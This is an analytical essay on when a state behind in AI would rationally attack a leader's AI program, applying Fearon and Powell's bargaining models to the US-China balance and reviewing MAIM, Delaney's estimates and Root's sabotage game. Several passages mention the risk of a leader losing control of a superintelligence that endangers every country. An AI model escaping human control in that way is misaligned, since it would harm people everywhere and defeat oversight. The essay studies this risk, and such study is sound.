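# When a state behind in AI would rationally attack the leader's AI program

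## Preventive attack and the present AI balance

Suppose a government learns that a rival state may soon have AI strong enough to change the balance of power between them. It can bargain while it still has leverage, try to catch up, or attack the rival's AI program before the balance shifts. Strategists have long studied this choice for growing armies and nuclear programs, and they now study it for AI, mostly with the United States and China in mind.

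All three options are already part of policy debate. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that meeting. It also urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

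An attack of this kind is preventive, meaning that it is intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is about to come. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to use. Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 is the textbook case of preemption, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both, but a preventive attacker needs a stronger reason to attack. It gives up a peace that might have lasted, whereas a preemptive attacker thinks war is coming whatever it does.

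The lagging state is the one whose AI program is behind and which expects to lose relative power as a result. The leader is the state ahead. The lagging state fears a power shift, which is a change in what each side could win by fighting. The simplest measure of a power shift is the change in the lagging state's chance of winning a war. If that chance is 50 percent today and will be 20 percent in three years, the shift is 30 points. The lagging state could attack through general war or through sabotage, which is any action short of general war that damages or delays a rival's AI program, from a cyberattack to a strike on a data center.

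Three more terms describe what the leader might be about to get. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though definitions vary somewhat. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor define the term and reports that most had in mind a system able to do valuable work at or above human level, over a wide range of tasks and with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to get its way against every rival and to keep that position.

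CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a state wealth or power. The state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work. A lagging state that attacks as soon as its rival reaches AGI may therefore be attacking a program that would never have threatened it, but if it waits to find out, it may act too late.

### Why war is a puzzle

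War destroys things that both sides want, so it is odd for two rational states to fight, even when they hate each other. Suppose they dispute a province, and both know that one of them would win a war over it three times in four. They could fight, lose soldiers and wreck part of the province, or they could divide it, with the stronger side taking about three quarters. Dividing it gives each side roughly what it could expect from fighting, without the losses. Some peaceful bargain of this sort should always exist, and the more destructive the war, the more room there is for one. Greed and fear do not explain why rational states fight, because a greedy state also does better by taking its share without a war.

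The political scientist James Fearon put the problem in this form in 1995, and most later work builds on two answers that he gave.

One reason two states can fail to reach a settlement is private information. Each state knows more than its rival does about its own forces and about how much it is willing to suffer. Each also has a reason to exaggerate both, since a state that looks stronger gets better terms. So two governments can hold honest but incompatible estimates of who would win, and then no division of what they are disputing satisfies both. AI adds to the uncertainty because satellites can find a data center but cannot show what software runs inside it or how capable the newest model is.

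The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about anything. The leader might sincerely promise to share the wealth from its AI and to leave the lagging state's government and borders alone, and the lagging state might gladly accept that over a war. But the promise has to hold after the power shift, when the lagging state can no longer punish a breach and the leading state may have new officials and new aims. The problem is worst when the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, because by definition no coalition of outsiders could enforce the deal either.

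The two answers call for different remedies. Inspectors, spies and shared test results can shrink the gap in what each side knows, but they do little for a commitment problem. They may even worsen it, since a lagging state that sees clearly how far ahead its rival is may become more frightened. A commitment problem would ease if the leader could restrict its own future actions, or if the lagging state had some assurance that did not depend on the leader's word. Much of the disagreement about AI and preventive war is about whether such an assurance already exists.

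### The balance in late 2026

The leader today is the United States, and China is the nearest state behind it. How far behind depends on what one measures.

The best long-running comparison of American and Chinese models is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The index combines results from many tests into one score. By that score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The data behind that estimate run to December 2025 and include DeepSeek-V3.2, which a leading Chinese company released that month and which scored about 145. OpenAI's o3, from April, scored about 147, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scored about 154.

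Evidence from 2026 is similar. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Many of the leading Chinese models in Epoch's data are open-weight, so the national gap may not have widened much early in the year. But Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, and some open-weight models are American.

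One widely quoted figure makes the gap look much smaller. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure is based on their scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference on it means little. On the usual reading of such scores, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the stronger model's answer about 56 times in 100. For everyday questions, the two countries' models are close to interchangeable. A military planner would care more about the hardest tasks, which make up little of what people ask on Arena.

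These comparisons leave out models that the public cannot use. The leading labs have stronger models than they release, and sometimes a model is never released. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) counts this episode among the drawbacks of moving too fast. A rival that judges the leader by its products will therefore tend to underestimate it. The leader may underestimate the rival for the same reason, and no outsider has a good measure of either side's unreleased models.

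The gap in computing capacity is wider and probably harder to close. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centers. They identified its cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate the likely number and type of chips. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

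Even the top of that range is small compared with the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times Horinger's central estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry from November 2026, projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 already has.

Comparing two sites gives only partial evidence about the two countries, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese campuses may match or slightly exceed Horinger. But their sales figures also indicate an American lead. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each worth about three quarters of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, well short of Colossus 2 alone. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, while Wang estimates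 roughly seven times as much. The gap in new chips is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they blame American export controls for keeping it from catching up.

The United States leads by months in models and by much more in the computers that train and run them. Parrack argues that only the lead in computers is dependable. China could erase much of the lead in models overnight by stealing a model or the research secrets behind it, but it would still need chips to run a stolen model. With nine times China's computing capacity, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers even if both countries had equally good models.

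The lead in months is also a weak guide because it doesn't show how much of the lagging state's progress depends on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own computing power, talent and data from what it draws from the United States, including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They focus on whether China would catch up if American labs slowed down, but the distinction also matters to a lagging state weighing an attack. A seven-month gap may be stable while the leader's work leaks, and start to grow once the leader stops the leaks.

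These figures measure months and chips, not power shifts as defined above. No one has shown how many percentage points a seven-month lead adds to a state's chance of winning a war.

### The positions and what divides them

Four positions dominate the debate. The first is that a lagging state would attack, because waiting would leave it vulnerable to a leader that cannot make a binding promise of restraint. Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, takes the second view, that nuclear weapons protect the lagging state because even a huge AI-driven advantage would not make it safe to invade a well-armed nuclear power. The third is that the lagging state does better by fast following, which means staying close behind the leader by copying, buying, learning from or stealing its advances. The fourth, held by supporters of a proposed form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM),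 is that the threat of sabotage can stop the leader from bidding for sole dominance.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone might think that nuclear weapons make general war irrational but still expect sabotage, or think that copying works now but will stop working once the leader tightens its security. Which combination is right depends on the answers to five questions.

1. How fast would an AI lead turn into military power? A slow change leaves the lagging state time to copy, rearm or bargain again, and a sudden one may not. The contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree even about which is safer. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, while Miles Brundage sees it in the speed of the race itself.
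2. Can the lagging state see how far the leader has got? It has to act on what it believes. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.
3. Would an attack set the leader back, and for how long? Destroying a data center removes chips. It does not remove what the leader's researchers know, or the copies of a model stored elsewhere.
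4. What would retaliation and escalation cost the attacker? A cyberattack that nobody can trace and a missile strike on American soil are very different gambles.
5. Which states have both the motive and the means? A state may have every reason to fear the leader's progress and no way to stop it, while one with the weapons to try may also have the nuclear forces that make trying unnecessary.

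## The bargaining model: when a shift in power makes attack pay

A simple model from the study of war can be used to work out when a lagging state does better by attacking than by taking the best deal the leader would have reason to honor. The answer depends on the size and speed of the power shift, the cost of war, and how much weight governments put on the future.

### Bargaining when nothing is changing

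The simplest version of the bargaining model has one period and no shift in power. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses a numerical example to illustrate why rational states should divide a prize instead of fighting over it. Two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting.

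Let p be the lagging state's chance of winning a war, and let kL and kR be the costs of war to the lagging state and to its rival, the leader, as shares of what is at stake. The lagging state expects p − kL from a war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. The leader expects 1 − p − kR, so it prefers peace as long as the lagging state's share is below p + kR. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war if it gives the lagging state a share between p − kL and p + kR. The width of that range is kL + kR, the combined cost of war.

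Fearon's result requires fairly mild assumptions. There has to be a true chance of winning, even if the two governments estimate it differently, and neither government can like risk for its own sake. The prize also has to be divisible, which may look doubtful for AI, since two states cannot both have sole dominance. Fearon answers that states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) adds that even two states that cannot split a prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction. But the loser of the draw would have a strong incentive to ignore the result, so an indivisible prize is a commitment problem too.

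### Adding a lasting shift

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives the condition for attack when the balance of power is changing. Here, the paper's declining state is the lagging state and its rising state is the leader.

Each year, the two states divide benefits such as territory, trade and influence. The lagging state's chance of winning a war is p1 this year and p2 from next year on. Whoever wins a war takes all the benefits from then on, and the damage from the war lasts as long as the benefits do.

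The weight on the future is d. If d is 0.9, next year counts 90 percent as much as this year, and the year after that counts 81 percent as much. This year then carries 1 − d, or 10 percent, of the total weight, and all later years together carry d, or 90 percent. Payoffs are scaled so that having everything forever is worth 1.

If the lagging state attacks now, it can expect

p1 − kL.

Suppose it waits instead. The most generous thing the leader could do this year is hand over everything, which is worth 1 − d. From next year the leader can fight a war worth 1 − p2 − kR to itself, and it will never settle for less than that, whatever it promised earlier. At most p2 + kR remains for the lagging state. So the best peace that the leader can credibly offer is worth

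(1 − d) + d(p2 + kR).

Attack pays if the value of fighting now is larger than this. Rearranging the terms gives

p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d) + kL + d·kR.

The left side is roughly the fall in the lagging state's chance of winning. The right side is the combined cost of war, plus what the leader could hand over before the shift. When d is close to 1, states value the future almost as much as the present, so a single year's payment hardly matters. The condition then requires the fall in the chance of winning to exceed the combined costs of war.

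The lagging state's decision depends partly on how much a war would hurt the leader. The more it would hurt, the more the leader will concede to avoid war, even after it has become stronger, and the more tolerable the later peace will be for the lagging state.

The calculation deliberately favors peace by giving the lagging state everything this year and the whole saving from avoiding war afterwards. If attacking is still better, it is better than any deal the leader would keep. Powell proves more generally that when a condition of this kind holds somewhere along every peaceful path, the game has no peaceful equilibrium. In other words, for any pair of peaceful strategies, at least one side would gain by changing its own. He found the same structure in models of coups, civil wars and wasteful bureaucratic rules. In Fearon's model of civil war, for example, rebels fight while the government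 is briefly weak because it will probably be strong again next year and take back whatever it concedes today.

The shift in power needed to make attack worthwhile depends heavily on how one models the cost of war. In Fearon's 1995 model, war has a fixed, one-time cost while the prize lasts forever, so the cost hardly matters to a very patient state. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that fighting permanently destroys some fraction of the prize. A very patient state is then sure to gain by attacking when the size of the shift, multiplied by the fraction that survives, exceeds the fraction destroyed. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys a third, the shift must exceed 50 points. If it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

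### Working the numbers

Take d = 0.9, and suppose that the leader's AI will cut the lagging state's chance of winning a war from 50 percent to 10 percent within a year. Suppose also that each side would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, whoever wins. The left side of the condition is then 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.29, so attack pays. For the lagging state, fighting now is worth 0.40 and the best credible peace is worth 0.28.

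If the cost of war doubles to 0.2 for each state, the left side of the inequality is still 0.41, but the threshold rises to 0.48 and attack is no longer worthwhile. The value of fighting falls to 0.30, while the value of peace rises to 0.37 because the leader has more to lose from a war and will concede more to avoid one. Whether an AI program is worth attacking can therefore depend on the cost of war, even when the program's effect on the balance of power stays the same.

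With the lower costs, the lagging state's chance would have to fall from 50 percent to below about 23 percent before an attack was certain to be worthwhile. With the higher costs, it would have to fall to about 2 percent.

The lagging state's current strength also matters. Suppose that costs are 0.1 each but the lagging state has only a 25 percent chance of winning today. Even if that chance is about to drop to zero, the left side is only 0.25, below the threshold of 0.29. A state that already expects to lose has too little to protect to justify an attack. In this model, a lagging state is dangerous when it is still strong but expects to become weak.

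### Why speed matters

Suppose the same fall from 50 to 10 percent takes four years, in yearly steps of 10 points. War again costs each side 0.1. The leader now has several years in which it can pay the lagging state not to attack.

One deal that would work gives the lagging state 80 percent of the benefits for four years and 20 percent after that. The table compares what each side would get by keeping to this deal with what it would get by attacking immediately.

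| Year | Lagging state's chance of winning | Lagging state attacks | Lagging state keeps the deal | Leader attacks | Leader keeps the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 5 onward | 10% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Neither side ever gains by going to war. If the leader accepted its 20 percent for four years while it was weak and attacked in the fifth, once it was strong, the war would be worth 0.80 to it, the same as staying at peace.

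The formula for a one-year shift leaves out the leader's option to wait, so it can miss an attack when the shift takes longer. Suppose the lagging state's chance of winning a war falls from 50 to 30 percent in one year and to 10 percent in the next. Applied to each year separately, the formula implies peace, because the left side is 0.23 in the first year and 0.21 in the second, both below the threshold of 0.29. But the leader knows that in two years a war will be worth 0.80 to it, or about 0.65 at today's value, and it will not agree to any lasting peace that gives it less. That leaves at most 0.35 for the lagging state, which attacks because it can get 0.40 by doing so now. If the same fall took three years, the lagging state could get up to 0.42 from peace, just enough to keep it from attacking. With four years, the state could get up to 0.48.

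Krainin (2015) used a more general condition for preventive war to reach a related conclusion, that slow shifts can cause war if they go on for long enough. He also found that the war may come only after a delay. For example, if both governments know that the whole 40-point fall will happen in three years, the lagging state has no reason to hurry as long as the present peace is at least as good as fighting. It can enjoy the peace and attack in the last year before the fall.

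Patience makes an attack harder to prevent. If d is 0.95 instead of 0.9, even the four-year decline ends in an attack, because a patient lagging state cares less about generous terms now and more about the poor terms that will follow. The decline would have to take six years for the leader to be able to offer enough to prevent one. As d approaches 1, where the future counts as much as the present, the speed of the decline matters less and less, until only its total size matters. Whether a shift is fast enough to cause an attack therefore depends on how much governments discount the future.

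In a 1999 book that he discusses in the 2004 article, Powell suggested that ordinary economic growth changes the military balance too slowly to explain war in this way, though he also thought it extremely hard to choose plausible numbers for such a spare model. He finds the best direct evidence for the mechanism in legislatures, where a party can lose most of its power in one election. If he is right about growth, an AI lead could cause war this way only if it changed the military balance much faster than economic growth normally does.

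### Who sets the terms

Under the deal in the table, the leader never gains by going to war, but in the fourth year it could give the lagging state less than it promised. The lagging state would probably accept this, since by then an attack is worth only 0.10 to it.

Fearon builds this problem into his model by letting the rising state make every demand. After the shift, the leader offers the lagging state just enough to keep it from fighting and takes the rest. If the costs of war last, as in Powell's version, attacking is then the better choice when p1 − d·p2 exceeds (1 − d)(1 + kL). With d at 0.9 and kL at 0.1, that threshold is 0.11, compared with 0.29 when the lagging state gets the whole benefit of avoiding war. A sudden fall in the lagging state's chance of winning from 50 to 43 percent would be enough.

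Under these rules, even the four-year decline ends in an attack. Next year the lagging state could expect only its value for fighting then, 0.30, which is worth 0.27 today. Even if the leader handed over everything this year, the lagging state's total would be 0.37, less than the 0.40 from attacking now. The leader's concessions could prevent an attack only if the decline took six years or more.

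If the shift in power exceeds Powell's threshold, attacking is rational however the two sides bargain. In the wide range between Fearon's threshold and Powell's, it is rational only if the leader can dictate terms. In real negotiations between great powers, the threshold probably lies somewhere in that range, but the leader's bargaining position would improve along with its AI, which is a reason to take Fearon's lower threshold seriously.

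### Fear of a bad peace

In this model, a declining state launches a preventive attack because, as Fearon argues, it fears the peace it will otherwise have to accept. It does not expect its rival to attack later, though people often assume that this is the motive. If the lagging state in the one-year example does nothing, there will be no war. It will be weak, the leader will demand most of what is in dispute, and the lagging state will give in because fighting would leave it worse off.

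Fearon's example is the American-led war against Iraq over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on it. Fearon argues that the war was meant to prevent this.

Fearon also looks at Germany in 1914, whose leaders clearly feared the growth of Russian military power, though the effect of that fear is harder to judge. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have followed a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which leaders in Berlin and Vienna feared would destabilize the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but there was little point in proposing this because nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger.

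Even so, Fearon does not think the preventive motive alone caused the war. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of decline made them much more willing to risk war, and uncertainty about what others would do helped bring it about. He suspects that other cases are similar. If so, a state behind in AI might never deliberately choose the best moment to attack, but in a crisis over something else it might take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

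This account also explains why some reassurances would fail. Even if the leader proved that it had no plan to attack, the lagging state would be just as worried, because a planned attack was not its concern.

The lagging state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the leader would have to keep offering good terms, and the lagging state would not need to attack today. But after the shift in the one-year example, war is worth nothing to the lagging state, because its 10 percent chance of winning is offset by a cost equal to 10 percent of the stakes, so the leader has no reason to believe the threat.

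A more promising way to avoid an attack is to reduce the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength, if this removes the reason to attack it. European governments once did something similar when one great power gained territory and the others expected, and sometimes got, compensation. A leader in AI could share chips or models, or slow down. The basic model leaves out this choice because it treats the shift as fixed, but in later models the leader decides how large the shift will be.

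### Other reasons to attack

Sharing the sources of power can also be risky, because a concession may make the other side strong enough to demand more. In 1939, Stalin demanded that Finland give up some small islands near Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

In later work by Fearon, which Powell reviews, such concessions do not lead to war as long as each one changes the odds only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single concession changes the odds sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. Selling AI chips gradually looks more like a series of small concessions. Handing over a frontier model could be more like giving up the pass, especially if the receiving state already had the computers to run it.

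A military advantage from striking first can have the same effect as a shift in power over time. A state that holds back to bargain gives its rival the chance to strike first, which lowers its own chance of winning. Powell shows that such an advantage can rule out peace under the same condition as before. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and the states are very patient, striking first has to raise a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points compared with striking second. A disarming first strike of the kind that worries Karl Mueller would create such a gap, whichever side had the better AI. But Fearon doubts that the advantage often causes war on its own. Leaders in 1914 had extreme beliefs about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more likely that such beliefs narrow the range of acceptable deals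 and make other causes of war harder to handle.

A state might also attack when no shift in power is coming, because keeping up is too expensive. Powell cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953. Eisenhower thought that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that paying for it indefinitely would lead to dictatorship or war, and he wondered whether the country might have a duty to "initiate war at the most propitious moment." The United States never started such a war. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if their combined spending on deterrence exceeds what war would destroy. For example, if each had to spend 6 percent of everything at stake every year, or 12 percent combined, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 10 percent. An expensive AI race could create this motive even if neither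 side ever pulled ahead.

### What the model assumes

The model treats each state as one person with one set of interests. But governments contain factions, and a war that is bad for a country can be good for the people in charge of it. Powell works through a case in which the ruling faction will probably lose office if it accepts a settlement but keep office if it wins a war. That faction may choose to fight even though both countries would gain from the settlement. It is more likely to do so if it expects to win, the war would do little damage, and holding office is valuable. The simplification also matters for the state ahead in AI. Private companies build the most capable American models, so a promise by the US government about AI would depend partly on firms with aims of their own.

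The model also assumes that both states know how large the shift will be and when it will happen. No government knows this about AI. If the leader's program in the one-year example might not change the military balance at all, and war costs each side 0.1, attack is certain to be the lagging state's better option only if it puts the chance of the 40-point fall at slightly more than two-thirds or higher. Below that, the leader could offer it a better deal than war. CNAS's point that AGI might bring little power is therefore an argument for waiting, provided that the lagging state believes it. Models with hidden progress drop the assumption of shared knowledge altogether.

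The same assumption makes the theory hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that researchers need to know how much stronger a leader expected a rival to become, but that the usual data record only how strong the rival was. If a government launched a preventive war over a shift that never came, such data would show no sign of its preventive motive.

Finally, the model rests on the assumption that the winner of a war takes the whole stream of benefits and the loser never returns to contest it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this explains why a war starts but not how fighting removes the commitment problem, unless one state destroys the other. After most wars both states still exist, and they must again make promises that nobody can enforce. The same problem arises for any argument about AI, because an attack on an AI program would usually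 leave the leading state intact. If the attack only delayed the program, the lagging state could face the same choice a few years later, against a leader that now expected another attack.

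## The case that a lagging state would attack

Some writers on AI think a race to superintelligence would create the kind of power shift that makes attack rational. The best-known forecast of this sort is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. It predicts that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the paper's model of deterrence, rests on this forecast. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible.

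The forecast doesn't depend on the leader having bad intentions. If the leader builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals can't defend themselves against it. If the leader loses control, the AI endangers every country, including those that had no part in building it. The bargaining model leaves out this second danger because its two sides disagree only about how much each gets. Even if the leader offered to share all the benefits of its AI, the lagging state might still want the project stopped, since a share is worth little if nobody controls the AI.

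Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents from the early nuclear age. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that it should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. In the early 1960s American officials studied ways to attack China's nuclear program before it produced a weapon. Serious people do consider preventive attacks, but the United States neither made Russell's threat nor attacked China. It held back even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas China, in attacking an American AI program, would face a country with thousands of them. On the other hand, a small Chinese arsenal threatened the United States far less than an American superintelligence might threaten China.

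### If racing makes sense, so does attacking

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions behind the case for the United States racing to superintelligence. The first is that whichever state gets superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean. If both are true, China and Russia have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival.

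Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but this contradicts the belief that they are well informed. The leader might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely because the required data centers are so large. Or the rivals might think they can win, in which case the race is close and the leader can't count on winning.

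The third exception seems closest to the present situation, in which Chinese models are some months behind American ones. If it is what is preventing an attack, the danger will rise as the American lead grows, because a state that no longer expects to catch up has less reason to wait.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a lagging state might attack despite the threat of nuclear retaliation, because it could try to keep the war limited. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps even small nuclear weapons against data centers and chip factories. Both sides would want to avoid a full nuclear exchange, so retaliation on that scale would not be certain. If a limited attack could wipe out the leader's advantage, a lagging state might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. In the bargaining model, the smaller the losses a state expects from war, the smaller the power shift needed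 to make an attack rational.

Some of what Americans write publicly about AI would also worry a Chinese planner. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

This is a strong argument against people who favor racing, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept their assumptions. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons would still protect China. Someone who agrees with him can reject both the case for racing and the forecast of war. The forecast also depends on delicate timing, because the military change has to be too sudden for rivals to match, yet they must see it coming early enough to attack.

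Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that governments would reason this way. The three risks in their title are that a rival wins the race, that the race starts a war, and that humans lose control of AI. They give several reasons to doubt that the race would start a war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. And it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

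They still think a state might take the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research on better AI, which then speeds it up further. The Cuban example only partly supports this. President Kennedy did risk nuclear war, but he chose a blockade over an air strike, and the crisis ended in a deal that included the quiet removal of American missiles from Turkey.

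Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. This resembles Fearon's account of 1914, in which fear of decline made German leaders more willing to take risks in a quarrel that began over something else. A war that began over Taiwan could spread to data centers, even if neither government would have attacked them in peacetime.

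### Putting numbers on it

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an explicit estimate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the lagging state, and divides the forecast into three steps.

1. China comes to expect that, if the United States alone had superintelligence, the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. He gives this about 70 percent.
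2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent.
3. If China does this, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He gives this about 60 percent too.

Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent.

Delaney calls the steps largely independent, but he also says that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, because he defines the second and third assuming the earlier steps have happened, so the steps don't need to be independent.

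The connection between these probabilities matters when one of them changes. Suppose Washington convincingly commits to harsh retaliation, and this cuts the chance that it backs down from 60 to 30 percent. That change alone lowers the total to about 13 percent. But Chinese leaders would know of the commitment, and if it cut their chance of acting to 40 percent, the total would be about 8 percent.

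Only the first two steps bear on whether China would attack, and their combined probability is 42 percent. This figure leaves out failed attacks, because Delaney counts the second step only if the delay reaches six months. His numbers also imply a chance of about 17 percent that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

Delaney describes his 25 percent as the chance that this whole process slows AI by at least six months. But by his own definition, that delay has already happened by the end of the second step, so the figure is the chance that China attacks with some success and the United States then gives in. It also leaves out the case in which the threat alone stops the United States from racing and China never attacks, although Delaney recognizes that a United States expecting an attack might choose not to race.

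The 60 percent in the second step covers every action on Delaney's list, which includes cyberattacks, hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, and conventional and nuclear strikes. He thinks China is much less likely to take the more severe ones.

The first estimate depends mostly on how quickly a small lead could grow once AI takes over AI research. If the lead grew too suddenly, China might miss it, and if it grew too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would leave China time to notice and respond. But influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, and even good spies can't tell a government what an unprecedented technology will do. Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably raise the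 first and second estimates, because it would make the danger more believable and more urgent.

The case for the second step is that China would not trust an all-powerful United States to leave the Chinese government alone, given the American record of regime change. The fear of escalation and the hope of copying the leader both weigh against an attack. China would also have no obvious moment to act, because the United States could build slightly larger data centers and train slightly larger models each year without ever giving it a clear provocation. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot one down, but the possibility probably makes it more careful. China could also start with small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were. States already accept cyberattacks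 as routine, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian data centers would be unprecedented, though less shocking during a war over Taiwan.

On the third step, Delaney thinks most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Their government could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns, and China might make the slowdown easier to accept by agreeing to limit its own AI. But American hawks might see any concession as surrender. Washington might also think China was bluffing, since China did not act on many of its past "final warnings". Or it might move its AI work into hardened underground sites and continue there.

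These are one researcher's judgments, and the total is sensitive to them. It would be 8 percent if all three were 20 points lower and 58 percent if they were 20 points higher. Other specialists disagree at least as widely. Among those who have written on preventive war over AI, Hendrycks and colleagues expect it most strongly, while a RAND group led by Zachary Burdette considers it unlikely.

### Sabotage as a stable outcome

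Delaney treats sabotage as something China does to the United States. In Philip Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), either country can sabotage the other. Root's first game is a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Suppose each country gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other sabotages. So both sabotage and get 2, although both would have gotten 4 by cooperating. Every prisoner's dilemma has payoffs in this order.

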